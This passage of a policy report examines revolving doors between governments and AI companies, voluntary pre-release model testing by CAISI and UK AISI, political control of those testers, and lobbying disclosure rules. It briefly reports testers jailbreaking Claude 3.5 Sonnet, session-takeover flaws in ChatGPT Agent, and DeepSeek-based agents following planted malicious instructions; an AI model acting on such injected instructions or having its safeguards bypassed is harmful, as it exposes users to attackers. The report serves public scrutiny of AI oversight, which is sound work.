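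The article suggests this could be cultural capture. An agency whose staff come from and return to one side of litigation may come to see cases as that side does, even if every lawyer is honest. Another possible explanation is that lawyers who like suing on behalf of shareholders dislike government work or pay.

Several people moved from technology investment into the Trump administration at about the same time as David Sacks. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, lists people from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, including Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Both the firm and the administration opposed strict AI rules. However, before he appointed any of them, Trump had already promised to scrap his predecessor's AI order. He probably chose people who already agreed with him, so their views may have shaped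 the details of policy more than its direction.

### Who has moved, and who counted them

Three organisations have counted moves between the US government and private employers in ways that are relevant to AI. Each chose its cases for its own purpose, so none of the totals measures the rate of such moves.

The best-known list is the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). The group campaigns against corporate influence in government and wants a future Democratic administration not to rehire the people it lists, especially for AI policy or procurement. Its researchers searched for senior Biden administration officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards, and checked their careers against biographies and government records. They counted chip makers, consultancies, industry groups and investment firms as AI companies,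 along with developers.

The list had 98 people when it launched on 3 August 2026 and more than 100 a week later. This is a minimum, since the count will probably keep growing as the search continues. The project's newsletter, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), lists 22 people at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir, so more than half of those on the list work elsewhere.

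A US president fills about 4,000 political posts, so even 100 people are a small share of an administration. Many of those who left in January 2025 needed new jobs. The Revolving Door Project concedes that some may have wanted to stay in government but lost their posts in the new administration's cuts. It has not counted how many went to universities, unions or charities, so the list cannot show that AI companies attracted an unusual number.

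The former officials' government roles are more informative than their number. Two of OpenAI's recruits came from the Commerce Department office that subsidised chip factories. Others had worked on defence, and at least two now work on national security at OpenAI, which sells to the Pentagon. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* describes Kelly as a former White House economic adviser. She was also the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested Anthropic's models. Her move is the closest parallel in AI to those of the examiners Tabakovic and Wollmann studied, but there is no public evidence that she favoured Anthropic while in government.

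Kelly had also left government when the new president took office, which makes contacts a weaker explanation for her hiring. Lobbyists with friends in the Biden White House lost those contacts all at once in January 2025, much as a lobbyist loses a contact when a senator retires. Companies that went on hiring Biden's officials must have wanted their knowledge, or expected them to be useful under a later Democratic president. Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* reported that Anthropic's hires had aggravated people working on AI in the Trump administration, and that the company had then looked for a Republican for its top government relations job.

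US federal agencies had to appoint chief AI officers from 2024, mainly to oversee the agencies' own use of AI. The think tank Brookings followed 27 people who had left the post and reported in *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the post is not mainly a route into AI companies. But someone who came from a technology company and returned to one would also be continuing an existing career, and chief AI officers buy AI products more often than they regulate AI developers.

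The third count concerns people entering government. *Corporate Capture at Commerce* (Everson and Pasternak, 2026), written for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, uses the financial disclosures of 112 Trump appointees at the Commerce Department, taken from a database maintained by the news organisation ProPublica. It identifies 30 appointees (27%) with what appeared to be the worst conflicts of interest.

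That share depends on their judgement of what counts as a significant conflict, and they did not apply the same test to an earlier administration. Most of the people they describe came from industries such as life insurance and weather forecasting. A few have a connection with AI:

- Juan Caro, who handles international affairs at the US weather and oceans agency, had consulted for Scale AI. The company has since commented on the department's programme for promoting American AI exports.
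- Joe Bartlett came from the drone maker Skydio, and is now deputy head of the bureau that controls exports, including AI chips.
- Jeffrey Kessler, who leads that bureau, had represented more than 50 clients as a lawyer, including Meta.

We cannot tell from an official's past clients how the official will behave. Kessler reportedly told investigators to handle the Megaspeed case by the book. However, Nvidia is not among the former clients that Everson and Pasternak name, so the case is only a limited test of his independence.

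US ethics rules bar federal employees from working on matters involving clients they represented in the past year, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers. By April 2025, at least 21 former lobbyists had joined or were due to join the administration in senior posts. The restriction has expired for anyone who took office that spring.

### Trump officials who joined AI companies

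Companies also hire from the administration in power, and those recruits still have friends in office. Dean Ball was the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, and left the White House soon afterwards. By August 2026 he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

The plan offers little evidence that Ball was courting OpenAI. It encouraged developers to release open models, which was not much of a favour to a company that mainly sells closed ones. He also spent time at a think tank between working at the White House and joining OpenAI. His knowledge of how the White House makes AI policy is still valuable to OpenAI, and his contacts there presumably are too.

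Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board in February 2026. He had also been finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors, so the company had nonpolitical reasons to want him. But Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and a director known to Trump's circle was clearly useful.

OpenAI has also hired people to work on state politics. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported three recruits with Republican and Democratic ties. One was Jessica Schumer, a former chief of staff of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, who came from Amazon. She left government about a decade ago, so no cooling-off period could apply to her. Her father, Chuck Schumer, leads the Senate Democrats. Revolving-door rules do not cover such family ties, and it would be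 unfair to assume that OpenAI hired her for them when she already had a long career in policy.

### Collin Burns at CAISI

Moves into government can fail because of the recruit's former employer. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, joined CAISI in 2026, and the administration removed him within days. The accounts of his removal conflict, including on how much his time at Anthropic counted against him.

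If the administration removed him because it was angry with Anthropic, the case is close to the opposite of capture, because the company had no influence over the appointment and the government lost a skilled researcher for a reason unrelated to his work. If officials instead feared that he would favour his old employer, the conflict of interest was real, but the usual remedy is for the recruit to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about that company.

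Recusal is harder in a body like CAISI than in most of government. CAISI deals with only a few frontier developers, so a former Anthropic employee who cannot work on Anthropic's models misses a large part of the job. They would also know how those models compare with the rival models they are still testing. This is a reason to hire from several developers, so that no one company's former staff have to do most of the work.

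The dispute over Burns left open who should lead such a body. Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July 2026 after three months in the job. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason.

### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

The British case is better documented because a minister answered a parliamentary committee's questions about it. Matt Clifford, an investor in start-ups, helped organise the Bletchley summit for Rishi Sunak and later advised Keir Starmer on AI. He also chaired ARIA, the public research agency, and much of the research it funds is related to AI.

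On 31 July 2026 officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. They assessed the conflict of interest and agreed safeguards in August, according to a letter by the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026). Clifford would remain chair but stand aside from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and nobody was to use information from ARIA to the company's advantage.

Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the government describing it as a global lobbying role. Among other questions, she asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying that he did not want his new job to "distract from the vital work that ARIA does". McDonald agreed that Clifford would stay until 6 November while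 the department started looking for a successor.

For those two months the department set stricter terms:

- Clifford should stand aside from decisions that could bring Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly through their effect on the wider AI sector.
- He should not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and should keep sensitive government information confidential.
- ARIA should agree no partnerships with Anthropic.
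- He should not use the chair, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile.
- He should raise any public position of Anthropic's that might conflict with his duties at ARIA.

ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using these measures, which was more oversight than most of the officials in this section faced. But "disproportionate" would not cover a decision that helped all the large developers equally. For example, ARIA has funded research on much cheaper AI hardware, which would be worth a great deal to both Anthropic and its rivals. Nor can anyone check whether a chair uses what he learned in the role when he talks to his other employer.

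McDonald's timeline suggests that publicity mattered more than the official assessment. In August, civil servants judged that Clifford could hold both jobs with safeguards. The conflict was the same in September, but by then Parliament and the press knew about it, and Clifford gave up the chair within four days. McDonald did not tell the committee what kind of conflict would have been too serious to manage through recusal, though he did ask officials to look at strengthening the process.

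There is no public evidence that Clifford favoured Anthropic as chair or adviser. The concern is mostly about what happens after his appointment, because he knows many of the people who make British AI policy and helped to write some of it. Anthropic would have found it hard to hire anyone with better contacts in British AI policy or more knowledge of the subject, so it is unclear whether it was paying for his contacts or his knowledge.

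### Cédric O and Mistral

France had a similar argument earlier, during negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Cédric O was the French minister for digital affairs until May 2022. In 2023 he became a founding adviser to Mistral AI, a new Paris company that develops frontier models, and bought a small stake for less than €200. French newspapers valued the stake at about €23 million by the end of the year.

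O became one of the best-known critics of the Act's planned rules for general-purpose models, and warned that they could kill Mistral. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and proposed that companies regulate themselves. The final law kept binding duties but made them lighter for most open models, including much of what Mistral released.

O's public campaign clearly matched the French position, and he had been a close ally of President Macron. But a French government with a promising national AI company had reasons to protect it whether or not a former minister worked there, and Germany, where O had no such history, took the same side. The French authority that vets former ministers' jobs had already told O that he could not lobby his former colleagues for three years. That restriction did not stop him from arguing in public or advising the company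 on what to ask for.

### Cooling-off rules

Most governments try to reduce the value of former officials' connections through cooling-off periods. These bar certain jobs, or more often certain kinds of contact with former colleagues, for a time after someone leaves office.

| Former officials | What the rules restrict | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Senior US executive branch staff | Contacting their old department for someone else to seek official action | One year |
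| US cabinet secretaries and the vice president | The same, and also contacting senior officials across the executive branch | Two years |
| All US executive branch staff | Representing others on a specific case or contract they worked on substantially | For life |
| Members of the US Congress | Lobbying Congress | One year for the House, two for the Senate |
| UK ministers and top civil servants | Lobbying the government; they must also seek advice before taking a job | Usually two years |
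| European commissioners | Lobbying the Commission on subjects they were responsible for | Two years; three for the president |
| Senior European Commission staff | Lobbying former colleagues on matters they handled | One year |
| Members of the European Parliament | Lobbying the Parliament | Six months |

The American limits mostly restrict former officials' contact with the government and still allow them to give advice. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, joined a large law firm, he could not appear before the agency for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. Similarly, a former White House official who joins an AI company can tell its chief executive whom to phone and what to say. President Biden's ethics pledge had extended the one-year limit to two years and barred some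 behind-the-scenes help, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

In the United States, an official who is negotiating for a job must also stand aside from matters that would affect the possible employer, and senior officials must tell their ethics office about the talks. This rule addresses favours to a future employer more directly than any waiting period. But it applies only once the official is looking for a job, and the patent examiners Tabakovic and Wollmann studied seem to have been lenient even towards firms they only might have joined.

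Until October 2025, Britain's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised former ministers and senior civil servants on taking new jobs. It could not enforce its advice, and critics called it toothless for years before the government abolished it. The prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards now handles former ministers, the Civil Service Commission handles the most senior civil servants, and departments decide about everyone else. The government said it expects ministers who seriously break the rules to repay their severance payments, a small penalty compared with an AI company's salary.

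One of the old committee's last cases concerned Rishi Sunak, who became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. The committee told him not to lobby the British government for the companies, or advise them on UK policy, until July 2026, two years after he left office. He had founded UK AISI as prime minister, so much of what he knows about British AI policy will stay relevant beyond that date.

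George Osborne, a former UK chancellor, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to run its work with foreign governments. He had left ministerial office nine years earlier, so the rules on jobs after office no longer applied to him. A company can therefore gain a politician's standing and contacts without any restriction by hiring one who left office long enough ago. It still seems reasonable for the rules to expire, as few people would want a ban on later jobs to last a decade.

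## Working ties between testing bodies and the companies they test

CAISI and UK AISI are linked to AI companies through those companies' former employees, and they also depend on the companies for the models they test. Neither body can order a developer to hand over a model before release, so the officials who look for a model's faults have to stay on good enough terms with its developer to receive the next one.

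### How voluntary testing works

Testing starts when a developer offers a model or agrees to a request for one, usually shortly before release. The two sides agree on which version the testers will get and for how long. Developers frequently give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. If a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, testers learn only that its refusals work. With the safeguards removed, they can see what information an attacker could get from the model by breaking them. Outsiders can't obtain such a version of a closed model without the company's cooperation.

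The testers then work under confidentiality, sometimes in classified settings, and report what they find to the company, which can fix faults before the public encounters them. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI said CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with another known attack, the flaws let an intruder take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

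After a test, the testing body or the company may publish the findings, or neither may. When the company builds another model, it decides whether to offer that one for testing too.

This last decision gives the company leverage, even if it never makes a threat. Suppose a tester expects to see ten more models from a developer and thinks a harsh public report has a one-in-five chance of ending the arrangement. Publishing would then reduce the number of models it can expect to test by two (0.2 × 10). If each round of testing finds flaws the company would have missed, an honest official with no interest in an industry job might conclude that the public is safer if the report stays private.

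The same reasoning can affect a test long before anyone writes a report. Testers may not ask for a version or a document that they expect the company to refuse. Testers who have a week will run the tests they already have and leave out slower questions, such as how the developer uses the model internally. A company that sees a draft can dispute individual sentences, and a month's delay may mean the findings come out after customers have moved to the new model.

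But companies also have reasons to keep giving testers access. Developers mention government testing when they launch models because it makes their own safety claims more believable. Sources at the top AI companies said they were cooperating partly to avoid more draconian steps, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. A company that withdrew access after a bad report would also draw attention to the report. No developer is publicly known to have withdrawn access because of a published finding. That could mean the risk of withdrawal is small, or that testers have been careful not to provoke developers.

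### The agreements with developers

The main agreements are short, and all of them are voluntary.

| Testing body | Developer | Date | What the developer agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) | Anthropic, OpenAI | August 2024 | Access to major new models before and after release |
| CAISI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | May 2026 | Testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research |
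| UK AISI, through DSIT | Anthropic | February 2025 | Continued research collaboration |
| UK AISI, through DSIT | OpenAI | July 2025 | Possible new programme for sharing technical information |
| UK AISI, through DSIT | Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Priority technical access to frontier models |

Meta is not a party to any of the agreements. The dates of the British agreements are a poor guide to when testing began, since UK AISI was already testing Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2024.

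Under the first American agreements, the U.S. institute would give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in collaboration with the British institute, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST said in May 2026 that it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and Trump's AI Action Plan, so the government can also reopen the terms. Neither announcement covers who decides whether a finding becomes public, one of the terms that matter most to outsiders.

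The agreement with Google DeepMind goes furthest of the three British ones. According to the text that DSIT published, it gives UK AISI access to models, as well as information about signs of accelerating AI progress and about emerging security risks. Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation* describes the agreement as not legally binding, so the British government could not enforce it if Google stopped providing access.

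Developers have sometimes withheld or delayed access to their models. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should test their models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given UK AISI pre-release access. Google told Time magazine in 2025 that it had shared its Gemini 2.5 Pro model with the institute only after releasing it. These lapses may have had ordinary causes, such as a rushed launch or a disagreement over security, but a regulator with legal powers would not have had to accept them.

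In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) described UK AISI in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* as highly effective but reliant on the goodwill of frontier developers. The next day, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British AI safety policy.

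### What the testers have published

Access has given governments knowledge that they could not have bought. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite DSIT's annual report. It has also used its tests to track the whole field, and reported in 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. Officials with figures like these are less exposed to information capture, because a company can no longer choose which facts about its model the government sees.

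Some published findings went against a developer's interest. In November 2024, three months after Anthropic signed its agreement, the American and British institutes published a report on the company's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got around the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, so it gave answers it should have refused.

UK AISI had been more discreet that May. It reported that five leading models were all highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, but it identified the models only by colour names. As a result, no company had to answer for its model's performance, and customers could not use the findings to compare the five.

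CAISI's harshest published report concerned a company that had no agreement with it. In September 2025 it said that AI agents built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI had no access to lose, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. The report also suited the administration, and Lutnick used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. Testers may be gentler with companies they depend on for access, but the contrast could just as well reflect a wish to promote American models, or a real difference in quality. The report on Claude also shows that an agreement does not always prevent an unflattering finding that names the model.

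By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, but only a handful of reports were public. There are good reasons to withhold many of the others. Publishing a jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help attackers, and a company is entitled to keep an unreleased product secret. These reasons weaken once the company has released the model and fixed the flaw, as OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent flaws shows. If that account is typical, the public learns about a flaw when the company is ready to disclose it, along with news of the fix.

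### CAISI in 2026

In May 2026 CAISI seemed to be gaining importance. It had three new agreements, and Lutnick had made it the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. But its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration had also just removed its director, Collin Burns, days after hiring him.

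In early June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026) summarises the Journal's account. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to go on testing models internally and working with other agencies.

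Chris Fall, Burns's replacement, resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November. Whatever the reason for Fall's departure, an acting head who also runs NIST is badly placed to argue with the White House about whether to publish a report.

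Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By October the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed an article in The Information, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the body six months earlier. If so, the change formalised an arrangement that had begun in spring, before the new agreements and the pause.

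On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, which had still not resumed publishing its research. ABC News, which carried the story, also reported a more hopeful view, that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

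### Political control and industry influence

A testing body can lose its independence to the politicians who oversee it as well as to the companies it tests, and the public evidence about CAISI points mostly to the politicians. No published account describes a company asking for the pause in reports. The Journal described an internal dispute in which some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. It described the order as a win for Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. OpenAI had publicly called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

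OpenAI's support may be self-interested. In March 2025 it proposed that companies working voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state AI laws, and a well-funded federal tester would make that proposal easier to defend. Still, a company that wanted to hide its test results would be unlikely to campaign for the body that produces them. All the developers benefit somewhat when no reports are published, because unflattering results stay private, but a benefit that nobody in the industry caused is not regulatory capture.

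Political control can make industry influence easier, though. Some critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's findings could now be "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". Instead of persuading the testers, a company could phone someone in the White House who now supervises them, and several companies' chief executives already have that kind of access. No such case has been documented so far.

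The export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable in June 2026 show how quickly a private warning can influence the government. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that, according to the Wall Street Journal, the controls were prompted by concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised with the White House. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the risk was no greater than with other models on the market.

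Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI models and is also one of its largest investors, so its motives are unclear, and Jassy may have been right to raise the alarm. But the government had told the body responsible for judging such claims to stop publishing. Outsiders therefore had no official test to compare with Anthropic's account, and Anthropic, which had lost its product, had as much reason as anyone to want one.

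Political control also extended to British testers. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that Cairncross's office had asked both companies not to give the models to UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy with every new frontier model.

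The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request by 11 October, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news. Until then, UK AISI could not insist on access, because it relied on the companies' goodwill, which turned out to depend on the White House. A British minister who wanted to publish a damaging finding about an American model would now have to consider possible retaliation from both the company and the White House.

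Politics can also narrow what testers look for without any pressure from a company. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new name matched the line that JD Vance had taken in Paris that week, and the government wanted good relations with Washington. Some people have also linked the change to the government's agreement with Anthropic, which it announced on the same day, but Anthropic's own concerns were mostly about severe risks, so it had little to gain from a change that mainly spared developers questions about bias.

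### What bank examiners show

Bank supervisors have the longest experience of working closely with the firms they check. In the United States, teams of examiners have spent years working inside the largest banks. Unlike CAISI, they have a legal right to see the records of the firms they examine.

After the financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim and a team of New York Fed staff, including Christopher McCurdy, interviewed people across the organisation. Their 2009 report described "excessive deference" to the banks, which made supervisors less forceful in finding problems and following them up. One person recalled seeing the capture "set in" within three weeks of starting the job.

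The report traced part of this to the examiners' need for a steady supply of information from the bank, which many expected to get more easily by avoiding confrontation. They had a legal right to the documents, but a bank can answer slowly, or answer only the question asked. A law giving UK AISI or CAISI access to models would therefore end the danger of exclusion, but testers would still need a developer's engineers to explain what they are looking at.

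The interviews took place after a disaster, when everyone had reason to look for an explanation, and the report did not compare deferential teams with tougher ones. A later case supports the report, though. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, and she concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding and fired her in 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed denied that the firing was connected to the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. But she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In the recordings, which journalists made public in 2014, colleagues urge her to soften her view.

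AI testers have less of this kind of contact. They mostly work in their own offices and spend weeks on one model, rather than years inside one company. Their closeness to industry comes more from their careers. The AI Security Institute advertises that its more than 100 technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Testers may trust former colleagues at these companies more readily and be more reluctant to embarrass them. The testing field is also so small that the same few people meet repeatedly at launches.

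Rotation is the usual remedy for examiners who grow too close to a bank, but the best evidence on it comes from rotating agencies, not individual examiners. Federal and state regulators take turns examining many American state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, uses this schedule to compare the ratings that the two regulators gave the same bank. Federal regulators downgraded banks almost twice as often as state regulators did. Banks failed more often where state regulators were more lenient.

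This is persuasive because the fixed schedule kept banks from choosing the softer examiner for a difficult year. But the economists found no sign that hopes of industry jobs explained the gap. State regulators seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. So the study is good evidence that a second examiner catches things the usual one lets pass, but it does little to show that familiarity was the cause. There is much less evidence on moving individual examiners between banks.

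For frontier models, the nearest equivalent is a second institute testing the same model. Britain and the United States came close to this in 2024, but they worked together, which made them less of a check on each other than two separate examinations would be. The White House's request in September 2026 took Britain out of the testing for a few weeks. Rotating testers among companies should be easier than in banking, where an examiner may need years to understand one bank's books. Someone who tests models for cyberattack skills can use much the same tests on Claude one month and Gemini the next.

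## What must be published, and what the records leave out

Outsiders know about much of the contact described so far only because somebody leaked it or a journalist asked for the records. Disclosure rules are supposed to make leaks and requests unnecessary by requiring companies or officials to report their dealings with each other. The United States relies mostly on companies to report, the United Kingdom relies mostly on government departments, and the European Union requires some reporting from both.

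### The main rules

| Contact | Where | Who reports, and what | How soon | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | US | Companies and lobbying firms with registered lobbyists: subjects, agencies contacted and total spending | 20 days after each quarter | Fines of up to $200,000, and prison for corrupt breaches |
| | UK | Departments: date, organisation and purpose of ministers' and senior officials' meetings. Consultant lobbyists: their clients | Quarterly; departments usually take about three months more | None for departments; up to £7,500 for lobbyists |
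| | EU | Commissioners, their advisers and Commission managers: meetings with interest groups, with minutes | Normally two weeks | No fines; a group can lose its registration |
| Calls and messages | US | As for meetings, with no separate list of calls | As for meetings | As for meetings |
| | UK | Scheduled calls appear with meetings; nobody has to list impromptu calls, emails or WhatsApp messages | As for meetings | None |
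| | EU | Arranged conversations count as meetings; spontaneous ones and text messages do not | As for meetings | As for meetings |
| Gifts and hospitality | US | Senior officials: larger gifts and paid travel, on a public financial form | Yearly | $200 for lateness, and larger fines for deliberate breaches |
| | UK | Ministers: gifts and hospitality, with values. Special advisers: the same categories | Monthly for ministers, quarterly for advisers | None in law |
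| | EU | Commissioners: gifts worth more than €150 | Public register | Reprimand, or loss of office or pension in serious cases |
| Loaned staff | All three | No general duty to publish who lent whom | None | None |

Disclosure rules are separate from the limits on what officials may accept. A US official could accept a permitted lunch from an AI company every few months without ever having to list one.

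### Why American chief executives rarely register

The main US law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, is broader than the British rules because it treats a phone call or text message to an official the same way as a meeting. But it applies only to people who meet a narrow definition of a lobbyist. According to the US House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbyist is someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact for a client, and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period.

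Preparation and research for a lobbying contact count towards the 20%, but few chief executives come close. One who works 60 hours a week would need to average 12 hours of lobbying a week over 13 weeks. A chief executive who phoned the president for half an hour each week, and prepared for two hours each time, would spend only about 4% of those working hours on lobbying. The test therefore covers people who lobby for a living but not people who can get a president on the phone. *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20*, a Congressional Research Service report, included changing the time threshold among the options for Congress.

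The company must register once it employs such a lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. Its reports list the subjects it lobbied on, the chambers of Congress and agencies it contacted, its lobbyists' names and its total spending, but not which officials it spoke to or when. Under the guidance, the 20% test applies to registration and not to reporting, so a registered company should presumably include the cost of its chief executive's lobbying in its total, where a reader would see only a slightly larger number.

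The Act also covers only contacts with certain officials, namely members of Congress and their staff, the president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, and political appointees elsewhere in government. It does not cover contacts with most career civil servants, even very senior ones. A company could therefore talk every day to the career scientists at CAISSI who test its models without making a lobbying contact. The guidance also exempts technical communications that a federal contract requires, but not attempts to influence policy or win another contract.

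### What American officials have to publish

No general law requires US officials to publish their meetings. An exception is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews draft regulations for the White House and publishes a list of its meetings with outsiders about each rule, including who attended. An executive order is not a regulation, so the list did not cover the calls and meetings about Trump's frontier AI order in May 2026.

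Presidents have chosen for themselves whether to publish White House visitor logs. Obama released most of them, Trump stopped in 2017, Biden resumed in 2021, and Trump has not published them in his second term. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the Freedom of Information Act does not give the public a right to logs of visits to the president's own office. Even published logs would leave out phone calls and conversations at Mar-a-Lago.

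Senior officials' financial disclosures can show that an official owns shares in Nvidia or used to represent Meta, but not whom the official talks to. Many part-time officials file their disclosures only in confidence, a practice David Sacks's critics complained about.

Freedom of Information Act requests can obtain emails and notes, but only from some offices. An agency such as the Commerce Department should answer within 20 working days, though many requests take far longer. The Act doesn't cover White House staff whose only job is to advise the president. A requester could therefore ask for a developer's emails to CAISSI but not its emails to the president's chief of staff. If the White House takes over more of CAISSI's work, some records that the public can request today may become unavailable.

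### The British returns and the lobbying register

Britain's statutory lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients. A company that sends its own staff doesn't have to register, and large AI companies mostly send their own staff. Transparency International UK found that at most 4% of the organisations in departments' meeting records were on the register.

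Campaigners often repeat this figure as a share of all lobbyists or all lobbying, which is not quite what the charity measured. The chair of the Ethics and Integrity Commission, an official watchdog, gives a similar figure in the commission's *A trustworthy government must embrace openness*, saying that consultants do 4% to 6% of lobbying. By either figure, the register omits nearly everything relevant to frontier AI.

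This leaves the transparency returns, the government's own lists of ministers' and senior officials' meetings. The government now publishes ministers' gifts and hospitality monthly, with their value, as Local Government Lawyer reported. It decided to keep publishing meetings quarterly, although two official committees had asked for monthly lists (Spotlight on Corruption, 2024). The public may therefore learn about a minister's dinner with an AI company sooner than about a private meeting on how to regulate it.

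Special advisers have to report even less. The UK government's *Special advisers transparency publications* covers their gifts, their hospitality and their meetings with senior media figures. DSIT's (2025) form for July to September 2025 has a column for the "Senior media figure", and the entries for Kirsty Innes, Darren Murphy and four colleagues all read "Nil Return". Because advisers don't have to report meetings with companies, any of the six could have met OpenAI regularly that summer and still filed an accurate return. For the same reason, Varun Chandra's meetings with technology executives came out only through freedom of information requests.

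Governments that don't publish special advisers' meetings with outside organisations are choosing not to, since Northern Ireland does publish them. OpenDataNI's *Special Advisers' Meetings with External Organisations/Individuals* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025 in a file of about two kilobytes.

Ministers also have no duty to report WhatsApp messages, emails or impromptu phone calls from lobbyists, according to Transparency International UK. The messages from Palantir to a health minister became public because a non-profit asked for them. Such requests work better in Britain than at the White House because British law covers ministers' offices and official business on private phones. But they depend on someone knowing what to ask for, and they take time. A requester asked DSIT on 8 April 2025 for records of Peter Kyle's meetings with technology companies, and DSIT released some of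 them 58 days later, almost 11 months after the first of those meetings.

### Changes in Britain in 2026

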